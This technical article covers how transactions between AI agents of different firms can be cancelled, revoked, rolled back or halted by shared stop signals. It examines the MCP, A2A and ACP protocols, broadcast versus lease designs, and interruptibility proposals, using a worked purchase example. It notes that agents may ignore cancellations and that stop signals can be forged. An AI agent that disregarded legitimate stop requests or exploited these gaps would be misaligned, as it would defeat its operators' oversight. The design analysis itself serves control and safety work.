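# Interruption, revocation and rollback in transactions between AI agents of different firms

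## Stopping, revoking and undoing a transaction between agents

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a language model, that plans and takes actions for someone, such as searching, writing to databases, placing orders and making payments. The person or firm it acts for is its principal. The firm that runs it, and has the technical means to switch it off, is its operator. Principal and operator often differ, as when a small manufacturer rents a purchasing agent from a software company. Firms have begun to let their agents deal directly with the agents of other firms. The other party to such a dealing, or its agent, is the counterparty. A counterparty's agent may pass part of the work to another agent, creating a delegation chain that can run through firms that have no contract with each other.

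Stopping a faulty agent inside one firm is mostly an engineering problem, because the firm owns the systems involved. Its staff can kill the agent's process and restore the database. In a transaction between firms, no one controls both firms' systems. If a buyer switches off its own agent, the supplier's agent will still carry on with the order it has already accepted.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists interruptibility among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. It notes that practice is more mature for some principles than for others, and that multi-agent systems and agent supply chains in particular are still being researched. It also states that developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects share responsibility, and that none of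 them can secure an agent alone.

### The protocols: MCP and A2A

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to its tools. The application that contains the language model, called the host, opens a separate connection to each server, and a server offers functions the model can call, data it can read and ready-made prompts. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) gives the host control over these connections and over the user's consent; a server should not see the full conversation or the other servers. The protocol cannot enforce consent or access control, so the specification leaves this to whoever builds the application. Since the revision of 28 July 2026, every request has been self-contained, with no protocol-level session, and long-running work has had its own optional extension, Tasks. Model Context Protocol (2026) put downloads of its main software kits at close to half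 a billion a month. Anthropic, which created MCP, donated it in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic co-founded with Block and OpenAI. Model Context Protocol (2025) explained at the time that the foundation's governing board decides on budget, members and new projects, while MCP's maintainers keep control of its technical direction.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects one agent to another. Ghumare's developer guide, *A2A v1.0* (2026), reduces it to four objects. An agent card is a file that states what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. A task is the unit of work, with an identifier and a state such as "submitted", "working" or "completed". Messages are what the agents send each other, and artifacts are what the task produces. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that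 June; the first stable version followed in March 2026. On 17 August 2026 the project joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), and its maintainers still debate breaking changes in technical steering meetings with a published schedule. The AAIF's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) counts more than 150 organisations behind the standard and reports production use in supply chains and finance. The figure comes from the standard's own host and counts backers, so it gives little idea of how many purchases between unrelated firms already use A2A.

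A2A treats the remote agent as opaque. The client sees the agent's card, a task identifier and the task's states, but not the agent's tools, memory, model or plan. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) presents this as a strength because the remote agent owns its execution and the client needs only a stable contract for assigning work and following the result. Competing firms would be unlikely to connect their agents on other terms. But opacity limits the client's control over stopping a transaction, because it can only ask the remote agent to stop and cannot check what that agent has actually done when it reports that it has stopped.

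Jones and Blount give the example of a restaurant's agent that uses a different protocol for each part of ordering ingredients. It negotiates with suppliers' agents over A2A and reads the restaurant's stock through MCP. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) then structures the checkout, and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) carries proof that someone authorised the purchase. One order can therefore use four protocols, and a message that ends the A2A task does not by itself return the money.

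### A purchase with four parties

In an invented example, a buyer's agent orders custom parts for 40,000 euros from a supplier's agent. The supplier's agent immediately books a truck through a carrier's agent for 1,800 euros, and a payment provider moves the buyer's money to the supplier. The supplier starts cutting metal 30 minutes after the order, and from then on cancelling the order wastes 6,000 euros of material and machine time. The carrier lets customers cancel free of charge for one hour and then charges 20% of the price, or 360 euros. The payment provider refunds the full 40,000 euros without a fee.

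| Order dropped after | Wasted cutting | Carrier's charge | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 minutes | 6,000 euros | 0 | 6,000 euros |
| 90 minutes | 6,000 euros | 360 euros | 6,360 euros |

These are the parties' combined losses, and the contract determines which of them pays. The cost rises in steps. Dropping the order is free at minute 29, costs 6,000 euros at minute 31, and still costs 6,000 euros at minute 59.

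The start of cutting is the order's commit point, the step after which an action can no longer be cancelled, only compensated. The carrier's one-hour mark only changes the price of cancelling, and the supplier can still cancel the truck at minute 90 for 360 euros. The booking reaches its commit point later, when the truck has made the trip. One purchase therefore has several commit points, each in a different firm, and A2A's standard task states do not mark them. The buyer's agent sees the state "working" at both minute 29 and minute 31, so it cannot tell that cutting has started unless the supplier's agent adds a message.

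A supplier could do better with what A2A already offers. Ghumare describes how an agent that needs an approval can put its task into a state called "authorisation required" and wait. If the client is itself working for another agent, it can put its own task into the same state and pass the request up the chain. A supplier's agent that paused this way at minute 30 would reveal an otherwise hidden commit point and let the buyer decide whether to proceed. The pause would delay every order, including the great majority that nobody wants to stop.

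### What interruption, revocation and rollback leave untouched

Suppose that at minute 45 the buyer finds that its agent misread a drawing and ordered the wrong parts.

Interruption ends work that is under way, either through a cancellation by the party that gave the task or through a stop signal, which may come from someone else. Here it halts the saw but does not reverse anything that has already happened. The metal is spoilt, the supplier still has the 40,000 euros, and the truck is still on its way unless someone also tells the carrier. If telling the carrier takes more than fifteen minutes, the free hour is over and another 360 euros fall due.

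Revocation withdraws a credential, an identifier or a permission before it expires. Once the buyer has revoked its agent's authority to purchase and the other parties have learned of it, the supplier refuses the agent's next order and the payment provider refuses its next payment. But the supplier accepted the current order while the authority was valid, so it continues cutting unless its systems check the authority again during the job.

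Rollback returns a transaction to an earlier state or to an acceptable equivalent. Between firms, it usually achieves only the equivalent, because actions such as cutting metal can't be reversed. The supplier refunds the price, releases the truck and settles with the buyer over the 6,000 euros. Each of these steps is a compensating transaction, a new action that offsets the effect of an earlier one. These steps don't repair the agent, so if it still misreads the drawing and still has its authority, it can place the same order again.

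To end an incident, an operator will often need all of these operations, and their order matters. Revoking an agent's credentials first keeps the problem from growing while people sort out the rest, but it may leave a buyer's agent unable to cancel orders it has already placed. Ghumare notes that under A2A's security rules, a task identifier alone should not give access to the task. The buyer therefore needs another identity, perhaps a human's account, with the right to cancel its agent's tasks, and it needs to arrange this with the supplier before anything goes wrong.

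### How many faulty actions get through

A repeated fault does more damage the longer it runs. A simple product gives the size of the problem:

*faulty actions = rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to propagate + time to take effect)*

The rate is the number of faulty actions per minute. The sum in brackets is the exposure window, the time from the first faulty action until no further one can take effect. Detection ends when a person or monitor detects the fault. Decision ends when someone with the power to stop the agent decides to do so, or when a rule triggers the stop. Propagation is the time the stop instruction takes to reach every system that must act on it, and the last term is the time those systems take to carry it out.

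Suppose a broken stock database shows the buyer's shelves as empty, so the buyer's agent repeats the same order every four minutes. The staff need 20 minutes to notice and 12 to agree on a response. The stop takes 3 minutes to reach the supplier and 1 minute to take effect, and it cancels all open and new orders. The window is therefore 36 minutes. At a quarter of an order per minute, the formula gives nine orders, worth 360,000 euros. The two oldest, placed 36 and 32 minutes before the stop, have passed their commit point and waste 12,000 euros, while the other seven cost nothing.

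| Term | Minutes in this case | What shortens it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 20 | Monitoring; a circuit breaker, which counts failures or anomalies from one counterparty |
| Decide | 12 | Agreement in advance on who may stop what; a circuit breaker, which acts without a meeting |
| Propagate | 3 | A shared stop signal; credentials that expire soon or that counterparties check often |
| Take effect | 1 | Task cancellation that agents check for between steps |

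A bulkhead, which caps how much of the supplier's capacity one buyer may occupy, limits the rate but does not change the window. Rollback reduces the eventual loss from each faulty action without changing the rate or the window.

The saving depends heavily on which term shrinks. With a perfect stop signal, propagation falls from 3 minutes to zero and the window to 33 minutes. Nine orders still go out (8.25, rounded up), though only one of them has reached the saw. If instead the staff decide in 2 minutes because they settled the rule beforehand, the window is 26 minutes, seven orders go out and none of them wastes any metal. In a case like this, it is better to start with the decision time than with signalling technology. Propagation time matters more when agents act faster. At sixty faulty price enquiries a minute, 3 minutes of propagation let through 180.

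The formula is only a first approximation because it assumes a constant rate, which is wrong if the fault spreads from agent to agent. Also, in a delegation chain, the instruction to stop passes from one agent to the next, so the supplier's agent may have stopped before the carrier's agent receives it.

### Agent infrastructure

Most work on making agents safe changes the agent itself, for example through training. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (January 2025), Chan, Wei and colleagues focus instead on agent infrastructure, which they define as technical systems and shared protocols, external to agents, that shape how agents interact with and affect their environment. They compare work on the agent to driver training, and infrastructure to traffic lights, roundabouts and emergency lanes.

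"Infrastructure for AI Agents" describes three functions of agent infrastructure. The first is attribution, which ties actions and properties to a particular agent, its user or another party through legal identities, certificates and agent identifiers. The second is shaping how agents interact with others, using communication protocols, devices that enforce commitments, separate channels for agent traffic, and oversight layers that detect when an agent needs intervention and let someone intervene. The third is finding and repairing harm through incident reports and rollbacks.

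The operations in the purchase fall under different functions, and building one does not give a firm the others. Revocation belongs mainly with attribution, because a firm can only withdraw a credential from an agent that others can recognise. Interruption belongs with interaction. Chan and colleagues propose, for example, closing a separate agent channel while keeping the human channel open when a malicious prompt is spreading from agent to agent. They classify rollback under response.

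Their distinction between tools that need wide adoption and tools that don't is even more useful for a firm with a limited budget. Agent identifiers and communication protocols are of little use until other parties recognise them. They argue that oversight layers and rollbacks help with a malfunctioning agent immediately, even if few others have them. They do not rank the tools, but suggest that actors with scarce resources might start with those that don't depend on adoption by others.

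The buyer can add an oversight layer without the supplier's cooperation, for example by requiring a human to approve any repeat order above 10,000 euros. It can also roll back changes to its own systems, such as its stock database. Rollback between firms, like an identifier, needs a willing counterparty. The buyer cannot recall the truck or refund itself, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that those who would have to undo an action may resist.

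Chan and colleagues expect network effects to favour creators with large existing networks, even over better designs, and point out that a dominant firm can gain from keeping its system incompatible with those of rivals. A poor standard is also hard to replace once it is widely adopted. Their example is the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell each other where to send internet traffic. The protocol accepts these announcements without verifying them, and in 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within Pakistan accidentally took it down worldwide. Networks have been slow to adopt a verifiable version. A stop signal that agents obeyed without checking its sender would have the same flaw, and a firm that switched to a safer signal alone would lose contact with every firm that had not switched.

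## Task cancellation in the protocols agents use

A buyer that has ordered the wrong parts loses nothing if it cancels before the supplier starts making them. MCP and A2A both have a message for cancelling work. Neither guarantees that the work will stop, and they differ in how much the sender learns about the result.

Specifications of this kind give fixed meanings to three words written in capitals. MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason, and MAY marks a free choice. A supplier whose agent disregards a SHOULD can therefore still comply with the protocol.

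### Closing the stream in MCP

Suppose the payment provider offers transfers through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, and the buyer's agent has just requested one for 40,000 euros. In the protocol's revision of 28 July 2026, *Cancellation* defines two ways to withdraw the request, depending on the connection. Over HTTP, the agent closes the response stream, the connection on which it is waiting for the answer, and the server MUST treat this as a cancellation. If the server runs as a local program, there is no separate stream to close, so the agent sends a `notifications/cancelled` message with the request's identifier and, optionally, a reason.

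The server SHOULD then stop the work, free the resources and send no response. It MAY ignore the cancellation if the request is unknown, has already finished or "cannot be cancelled". The last exception is wide because the specification does not define which requests cannot be cancelled. A transfer that the provider has already handed to a bank would be an obvious example. If a response arrives after the client has cancelled, the client SHOULD ignore it.

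These rules work well for a database search, because a client that cancels a search no longer needs the result. After cancelling a payment, however, the buyer still needs to know whether the transfer went through. The provider sends nothing if it stopped the transfer, and if it let the transfer go through, it has no open stream on which to report it. The buyer has to find out another way, for example by checking its account.

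When a stream closes, the provider can't tell whether the buyer changed its mind or its network failed, and it must treat both as cancellations. The Model Context Protocol recommends a time limit on every request, after which the client should cancel, so a limit that is too short can make the client try to cancel a valid payment.

Before this revision, the November 2025 version of Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* let either party cancel requests it had sent. Servers sent requests too, for instance to ask the user for missing information. Now only the client cancels requests, and a server may send `notifications/cancelled` only when it ends a client's subscription to updates. This is probably because the protocol no longer lets servers send clients unsolicited requests (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026, *Tasks Extension*), which leaves servers little to cancel.

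### Cancelling a long-running MCP task

An order for custom parts takes too long to complete over a single open connection. For such work, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has an optional Tasks extension, which lets a server respond to a call with a task identifier instead of a result. The server alone determines whether to do this. The client then checks the task's status periodically with `tasks/get`. MCP's *Tasks* defines five possible statuses: working, input required, completed, failed and cancelled.

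The client cancels a task by sending `tasks/cancel` with the task's identifier. If the identifier is valid, the server MUST reply with an empty acknowledgement, which confirms only that it received the request. The task may stay in "working" afterwards and may even end as "completed". The extension describes cancellation as cooperative, meaning that the server decides whether and when to comply and "is not obligated to actually stop the work".

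In the November 2025 design, the reply to `tasks/cancel` contained the task's state just after the cancellation attempt. A buyer could see at once whether the state had changed, but now it has to call `tasks/get` to find out.

The extension also allows the client to delete everything it holds about a task as soon as it has sent the cancellation. That saves memory, but it would be a mistake for the buyer, who needs the task identifier to find out whether the supplier's server finished the order anyway. If the buyer's agent loses the identifier in a crash, it can't look it up again, because the 2026 version has no method for listing tasks. Model Context Protocol therefore recommends that clients save task identifiers where they survive a crash. Even a saved identifier may stop working, since the server can set a lifetime for each task and delete the task when it expires.

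In this extension, "failed" covers only errors in the protocol itself. If the supplier's ordering function runs and returns an error such as "out of stock", the task still ends as "completed", with the error inside the result. A buyer's agent that tried to cancel the order and reads only the state would wrongly conclude that the cancellation came too late and that the supplier has made the parts.

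### CancelTask in A2A

A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines nine task states in version 1.0.

| State | Meaning | Effect of `CancelTask` |
|---|---|---|
| Unspecified | The state is unknown | No rule |
| Submitted | The agent has acknowledged the task | May succeed |
| Working | The agent is working on the task | May succeed |
| Input required | The agent is waiting for information | May succeed |
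| Auth required | The agent is waiting for authentication | May succeed |
| Completed | The task ended successfully | Error |
| Failed | The task ended with an error | Error |
| Canceled | The task ended through cancellation | Error |
| Rejected | The agent declined the task, at the start or later | Error |

The client calls `CancelTask` with the task's identifier. The server attempts to cancel the task and returns it in its updated state, so the first reply gives the client more information than it does in MCP. If the task is not in a cancelable state, the server returns a `TaskNotCancelableError`. The specification does not guarantee success, because the task may already have ended or the agent may not support cancellation "at its current stage". A supplier can therefore refuse once the saw is running, even though the task is still in the "working" state.

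A client may repeat a `CancelTask` request. The specification describes the operation as idempotent, meaning that several identical requests have the same effect as one, but the replies can differ. `TaskNotCancelableError` covers tasks that the server has already cancelled, and a second request may produce a `TaskNotFoundError` if the server has also deleted the task. The buyer's agent should not treat an error on the second attempt as proof that the first one failed.

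Under the A2A Protocol, the server's access rules determine who may call `CancelTask`. The server must reject callers that lack valid credentials or the necessary permission, and it should not reveal the existence of a task to a caller that may not see it. The definition of `CancelTask` does not reserve the operation for the client that created the task.

An A2A client cannot cancel a task until it has the task's identifier, which the server creates. By default, a client that sends an order with the ordinary call receives the task and its identifier only when the task ends or needs input. The buyer's agent can get the identifier sooner by asking for an immediate return or by opening a stream, whose first item is the task. It can also look for the identifier with `ListTasks`, which A2A has kept while MCP has dropped its equivalent. Closing a stream does not cancel an A2A task, which continues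 independently of its streams. A developer who tries to cancel that way, as in MCP, would leave the supplier working.

### Systems in which the receiver has to answer

The Agent Client Protocol (ACP) connects code editors to coding agents. It has few uses in a purchase, but it treats the requester's uncertainty differently. The ACP project announced on 29 June 2026 that request cancellation was stable (Agent Client Protocol, 2026). Either side can ask to cancel one of its own outstanding requests by sending `$/cancel_request` with the request's identifier, though support for the message is optional. ACP's *Cancellation* requires a receiver that supports it to still answer the original request, either with a valid response, such as a partial result, or with a standard error code for cancelled requests.

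The Agent Client Protocol (ACP) requires a response to a cancelled request, whereas MCP's core rules recommend sending none. If the work finishes before the cancellation takes effect, ACP's design document for this feature, *Request Cancellation*, tells the receiver to send the normal response and ignore the cancellation. This is the better rule for purchases, because a buyer needs to see an order confirmation even if it arrives after an attempt to cancel. An agent that stops on its own, for example because it has run out of resources, should send the same error code as one that obeyed a cancellation, so the code alone doesn't show who ended the work.

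The defence company Anduril goes further and has the receiver report a refusal. Its task manager passes tasks to drones, robots and people. Anduril's *Operate on tasks* explains that an operator's cancellation takes effect immediately if the manager has not yet sent the task out. Otherwise, the manager forwards the request to the agent, which decides whether to accept it. If the agent accepts, it marks the task as ended, with a cancellation code. If it refuses, it leaves the status unchanged and attaches a rejection code and a message, which in Anduril's sample program is "Task is already active, and cannot be cancelled."

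A supplier can also explain a refusal in A2A, because every error must contain a readable message and may contain structured details. Its agent could reply that cutting began at 10:30 and that stopping now would waste 6,000 euros. But the specification does not require the message to give a reason for the refusal. The reply also goes only to the caller, whereas Anduril records the refusal on the task, where everyone who follows the task can read it. Anduril can do this because one task manager keeps the record for all participants, but the buyer and the supplier would first have to agree on who keeps their shared record.

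### A cancellation that arrives one second late

Suppose the buyer's agent sends `CancelTask` one second before the supplier starts cutting at minute 30, and the message takes two seconds to reach the part of the supplier's system that controls the saw.

1. One second before minute 30, the task is in the state "working" and cancelling would cost nothing. The buyer's agent sends the request.
2. At minute 30 the saw starts, and cancelling now wastes 6,000 euros. The state is still "working".
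3. One second later the request arrives. The supplier's agent can refuse it, or it can stop the saw and return the state "canceled".

A2A allows the supplier's agent either to refuse the cancellation or to stop the work. If it refuses, the supplier finishes parts that the buyer can't use and keeps the 40,000 euros until the two firms settle the matter. If it stops, the buyer's agent receives the status "canceled", the same status it would have received a minute earlier, when canceling would have caused no loss.

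The supplier's agent may or may not have released the truck, which adds to the confusion. The table shows what the buyer's agent can receive and which situations may have caused it.

| The buyer receives | What may have happened |
|---|---|
| State "canceled" | The supplier stopped before cutting or after it, and it released the truck or forgot about it |
| State "working" | The supplier is still trying to stop, or it has carried on with the order |
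| `TaskNotCancelableError` | Cutting has gone too far, the order is finished, it has failed, or an earlier cancellation worked |
| `TaskNotFoundError` | The supplier has deleted an ended task, the identifier is wrong, or the caller lacks permission |
| No reply | The request got lost, or it arrived and the reply got lost |

The buyer can resolve some of these cases. If it gets no reply, it can safely resend the request. After a `TaskNotCancelableError`, it can call `GetTask` to check whether the task completed, failed or was already canceled. A task still in "working" may reach a final state later.

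Polling does not resolve the first row, however. "Canceled" means that the task ended before completion, but it does not indicate what side effects occurred. If the supplier stopped in time and released the truck, the loss is zero. If it stopped in time but the truck still makes the trip, the loss is 1,800 euros. If it stopped after cutting began, the loss is 6,000 euros if the truck was released and 7,800 euros if it was not. Compensating transactions are meant to offset such losses, but the buyer must first know that the losses exist.

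The supplier's agent can add a message to the final state, but the A2A Protocol warns against relying on messages for critical information. A client that loses its stream and reconnects may miss some, and the agent decides which ones to keep in the task's history. The supplier could instead return an artifact that lists the spoilt material and the bookings it has released. A message announcing that cutting has started has the same weakness, and only a pause at minute 30 would remove the race itself.

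### One hop at a time

When the supplier's agent booked the truck, it became the client of the carrier's agent and received a separate task identifier. The buyer's cancellation applies only to the task between the buyer and the supplier. An A2A task object has fields for its own status, history and results, but none for tasks that the agent handling it has created elsewhere, so the buyer normally does not know the carrier's identifier. If the buyer did obtain it and tried to cancel the truck, the carrier's server should answer as if no such task existed. The carrier will learn of the cancellation only if the supplier's agent passes it on.

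None of the cancellation rules in MCP, A2A or ACP requires a server to pass a cancellation on to the agents it has delegated work to. The rules for `notifications/cancelled` and `tasks/cancel` describe one client and one server. A2A defines `CancelTask` as a request that the server try to cancel the specified task and return its state, and the definition does not mention work that the server has delegated.

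Agent Client Protocol (ACP) came closest to such a rule but then withdrew it. A draft it still displayed in March 2026 stated that a receiver supporting cancellation MUST cancel the request "and all nested activities related to that request". The stable text replaces MUST with MAY. Agent Client Protocol describes passing a cancellation on to other parties as "not an automatic or mandatory cascade" and adds that the next receiver may still complete its request normally. Even the stricter draft therefore could not have guaranteed that the last agent in a chain would stop.

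The forthcoming second version of ACP does contain one such recommendation. Agent Client Protocol's *Cancellation* recommends that when an editor cancels a whole session, the agent cancel each pending permission request. But the agent sent those requests to the same editor, so the cancellations never reach a third party. Stopping a whole delegation chain requires a stop signal designed for that purpose.

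A supplier that wants to forward cancellations has to build the link itself. Its agent must store the carrier's task identifier with the buyer's order, call the carrier when the buyer cancels, and wait for the result before reporting "canceled". In the example, it can cancel with the carrier free of charge until minute 60. If it reports first and calls the carrier later, the buyer will have stopped checking the order by the time the free hour ends.

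### Who may send the request

Often only the party that made a request can cancel it. MCP's core rules let a client cancel only the requests it issued, and the second version of Agent Client Protocol matches a cancellation's identifier only against requests from the same sender. Under rules like these, the carrier could not stop a buyer's agent that ordered the same parts every four minutes, even if the carrier's dispatcher saw the pattern long before the buyer's staff did. The carrier could only decline the bookings it received.

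The rule is looser when a task continues after its connection closes. A2A uses permissions to decide who can cancel, which lets a human at the buyer's firm cancel the agent's orders. According to *Cancel Agent Task*, from the agent framework Agno, a caller on a server with individual permissions needs `agents:run`, or a broader permission, to cancel an agent's task. Anyone allowed to stop an agent can therefore also run it, which is awkward for a firm that wants its night staff only to be able to stop agents.

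For the MCP Tasks extension, Chang and McCaffrey require servers to check on each request that the client has permission to access the task. They also concede that many servers can't link a task to a particular caller. On those servers, the task identifier is the only protection, and anyone who obtains it can forge a cancellation of the order. Identifiers must therefore be too long and random to guess, but that doesn't protect a task whose identifier has leaked.

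All of this applies to requests from outside. The party doing the work can end it whenever its own operator wishes, and an agent can use A2A's "rejected" state to decline a task even after starting it.

### Cancellation in software kits

Most developers use software development kits (SDKs) instead of writing protocol messages by hand. The A2A project offers SDKs in six languages, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. In the Python SDK, an incoming `CancelTask` request triggers a function named `cancel`. The agent's developer has to write what this function does, because the way to stop a task depends on the work the agent is doing.

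In many published examples, the `cancel` function does not cancel anything. A June 2025 copy of the A2A Protocol project's beginner tutorial has a sample agent whose `cancel` function only raises the error "cancel not supported". An example agent in Agno's documentation did the same in July 2026, although Agno's own server software offers a way to cancel. A beginner's example need not support everything, but developers copy examples, and an agent built from one may go into service with this function unchanged.

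The gap also exists in at least one ready-made framework. According to preview documentation from May 2026, the A2A component of Strands Agents could not cancel tasks and returned an `UnsupportedOperationError` for every attempt. Later versions may behave differently. Google Cloud's *Method* page for cancelling A2A tasks says that clients should expect no further updates after a cancellation "if supported", which would also leave a buyer without news of the truck.

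These few examples don't show what share of working agents can cancel, but they do show that an agent can accept orders over A2A and be unable to stop any of them. A buyer can't learn this from the supplier's agent card, which has fields for streaming and push notifications but none for cancellation. The safest course is to place a small test order and cancel it before trusting the supplier's agent with 40,000 euros. The test should also cover the truck, since an agent may stop its own work correctly and still leave its bookings in place.

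### Why the designers left the decision to the receiver

Chang and McCaffrey justify the empty acknowledgement by noting that, in large systems, the server that receives a cancellation is often not the one doing the job. A separate worker program controls whether and when the task stops, so the receiving server would have to look up the task's state to include it in the reply. That state would often only repeat what the client's next `tasks/get` returns. An empty reply also keeps clients from assuming that the task has stopped just because the server received the request.

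ACP's designers give a more basic reason for not making cancellation mandatory. Some programs cannot read new messages until they finish their current task, so a mandatory rule would exclude them or force them to break it. A2A's opacity provides another argument when the agents belong to different firms. A buyer that could force an immediate stop would in effect be operating the supplier's factory without knowing what its machines were doing. The stop might jam a saw or damage a tool, and only the supplier can judge when stopping is safe.

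These are good reasons to let the receiver decide whether to cancel, but weaker reasons to let it withhold that decision from the client. Chang and McCaffrey demand more certainty when a server creates a task than when it cancels one. A new task must be visible to the next query, because otherwise the client could not tell a lost task from a slow one. They accept a delay for cancellation because, they argue, the client can keep asking whatever the outcome, so its behaviour does not depend on it.

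A buyer that cancels an order for the wrong parts still needs the right ones. If its agent treats the acknowledgement of the cancellation request as success and immediately places the corrected order, but the supplier completes the first order anyway, the buyer has committed 80,000 euros instead of 40,000. The agent should therefore hold the new order until the first task reaches a final state. The supplier controls how long that takes, because the Tasks extension sets no deadline for acting on a cancellation. The two firms can set one in their contract and also require the supplier to state what the cancelled order has already cost.

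## Stop signals shared by several operators

Unlike a cancellation, a stop signal can reach many firms at once and can come from someone other than the party that gave the task. When the broken stock database makes the buyer's agent repeat its order, the carrier's dispatcher could send one stop signal, and all four firms would stop acting on the buyer's orders. The firms would first have to agree on what the signal contains, how it is sent and what an agent does when it can't receive messages.

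### What the signal must contain

A bare "stop" leaves the receiver guessing. A usable signal needs at least six fields.

| Field | The dispatcher's signal | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The carrier, with a digital signature | Anyone can halt the purchase with a forged message |
| Scope | All orders from the buyer's purchasing agent | The supplier also stops work for other customers |
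| Reason | Five identical bookings in 16 minutes | The buyer's staff don't know where to look for the fault |
| Expiry | Two hours | An old signal blocks orders long after the repair |
| Required safe state | Finish the current cut, hold payments, keep trucks at the depot | The saw stops halfway through a cut |
| Conditions for resuming | The buyer confirms that its stock database is correct | Each firm restarts when it likes |

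Scope is the hardest field to get right. A signal limited to one task would stop a single order, but the buyer's agent would place the next one four minutes later, so a signal for the whole agent fits this case. If the buyer rents its agent from a software company and an attacker has taken over that company's systems, the signal has to cover everything that company runs. If the underlying language model has a defect, the signal has to cover that model version at every operator that uses it. Such a signal also stops many healthy agents, and it may miss some faulty ones because A2A agents don't have to disclose their models.

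A safe state is a condition in which a stopped system does no further harm, and the system need not be switched off to be in one. Safe states differ by type of work, so the firms should agree on each one beforehand. The stop signal then only needs to refer to the agreed state. Factories have had to solve the same problem for emergency stops on machines from different makers.

A stop signal can expire before the conditions for resuming are met. If the database is still broken when the signal expires after two hours, the agents should not restart automatically. It seems best to treat expiry as a deadline for the issuer, who must either leave the decision to each firm or renew the signal, which makes someone look at the case again.

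Some tools inside single firms already record part of this. On the agent platform of T-Systems, a German IT company, an administrator can set the scope of a stop to all running agents or only those with a particular agent or customer identifier. The audit log records the issuer and the reason. A firm can manage without the other fields internally because the people who stopped its agents can also restart them.

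A complete stop may also be more than the situation needs. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six interventions besides allowing or denying an action: pause the agent, escalate to a human, narrow its permissions, modify the action, defer it until a condition holds, or roll back its effect. Narrowing would suit the repeated orders, because the buyer's agent would lose the right to place orders but could still cancel them, and the buyer would not need a separate account to clean up. Tallam designed the architecture for systems within a single enterprise and has tested the core of its decision engine, but has not yet run a full test with a working agent.

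### The interruptibility requirement in "Distributional AGI Safety"

The best-known proposal for stopping agents across a whole network comes from *Distributional AGI Safety*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues. The paper considers the possibility that general intelligence will first appear in a group of narrower agents that trade skills and delegate work to each other. It proposes letting such agents deal with each other only inside a controlled market with safety requirements for entry.

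One of these requirements is interruptibility. Trusted and authorised overseers should have standard ways to stop a single action or an agent's entire execution. Tomašev and colleagues think automated oversight systems may also need some of this power, because they can react faster than people. Stopping one agent is not enough if it has delegated work, so they also ask for reliable tracking of every sub-process an agent has started or passed to another agent in the market. They also want procedures for resuming safely when analysis finds the interruption was unwarranted.

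Other parts of the proposed market would make this easier. A central directory would hold an unforgeable identifier for each agent, tied to its legal owner, including agents that other agents create. A tamper-evident log would let overseers trace a harmful result back through the chain that led to it. Halts would vary in severity. Overseers could raise transaction costs or limit the request rate of particular agents, and in the extreme case pause all non-essential activity. Full operation would resume only after someone had classified the anomaly and, where necessary, contained it.

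Tomašev and colleagues do not specify a message format for the stop or a method for tracking delegated work. They also rely on a market operator that can exclude an agent that won't obey a stop. Open commerce has no such operator, and a supplier can accept orders over A2A without anyone's admission. The proposal tracks work only within the market, so if the carrier passes the trip to a haulier outside it, the overseers can no longer follow the truck. They describe their framework as one for a future network of agents, not for today's.

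### Broadcast

In a broadcast design, agents run until someone tells them to stop.

1. Each firm registers an address where its systems receive stop signals.
2. The agents work without asking for permission.
3. When something goes wrong, the issuer sends the signal to every registered address within its scope.
4. Each receiver checks the signature, moves the affected agents to their safe state and returns a confirmation.
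5. The issuer repeats the signal to anyone who has not confirmed.

Sending a stop signal only in an emergency creates no network traffic the rest of the time. It can also be fast, since a message usually arrives within a second or so. But a firm that receives nothing can't tell whether all is well or the signal was lost. The design is fail-open, which means that agents continue when they can't check whether they should.

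### Lease

In a lease design, agents stop unless someone renews their permission.

1. The issuer gives an agent permission to act for a fixed time, say 60 seconds.
2. The agent requests a renewal every 20 seconds.
3. To stop the agent, the issuer refuses the next renewal or does not answer.
4. When the permission runs out, the agent moves to its safe state.

A heartbeat works in nearly the same way. The issuer sends a short message at regular intervals, and an agent stops after missing several in a row. Both are fail-closed, meaning an agent stops if it can't check its permission.

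The length of the lease determines both how quickly an agent stops and how long a network outage it can tolerate. If a lease lasts *L* seconds and the agent renews it every *R* seconds, it always has between *L − R* and *L* seconds left, ignoring the travel time of messages. With the numbers above, an agent that gets no answer stops 40 to 60 seconds after the issuer decides to end its permission, and an outage shorter than 40 seconds doesn't stop any agent. Extending the lease to two minutes lets agents keep running through an outage of 100 seconds, but a faulty agent may then run for up to two minutes after the issuer decides to stop it.

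Suppose the supplier checks the buyer's permission before accepting an order, and its connection to the issuer fails for ten minutes while its connection to the buyer still works.

| Situation | Broadcast | Lease of 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty buyer's agent, network works | Orders stop within seconds | Orders stop within a minute |
| Faulty buyer's agent, ten-minute outage | Two or three more orders get through | At most one more order gets through |
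| Healthy buyer's agent, ten-minute outage | Nothing changes | Orders wait for about nine minutes |
| The issuer's server crashes | Agents continue and nobody can send a stop | All agents stop until the server returns |

The last row shows the main objection to a lease that many firms share. If 500 firms depend on one issuer, a crash there halts the business of all 500. A group of issuers, any of which can renew a lease, would reduce this risk, but a stop could not take effect until every issuer had learned of it.

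Firms could combine the two designs, using a broadcast for speed and a lease as a backstop for agents that the broadcast fails to reach. The rule could also vary by action. The payment provider should probably require a valid lease for every transfer, because waiting a few minutes does little harm and a wrong transfer puts 40,000 euros at risk. The supplier should let the saw finish its cut even if the lease expires, so that a network fault doesn't waste metal.

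For a lease to work, the agent must count the time from when it requested the renewal, because counting from when the answer arrived would let a slow answer lengthen the lease. The supplier and the payment provider also need to check the lease and enforce the limit themselves, since an agent that misreads its stock database may also misread its permission.

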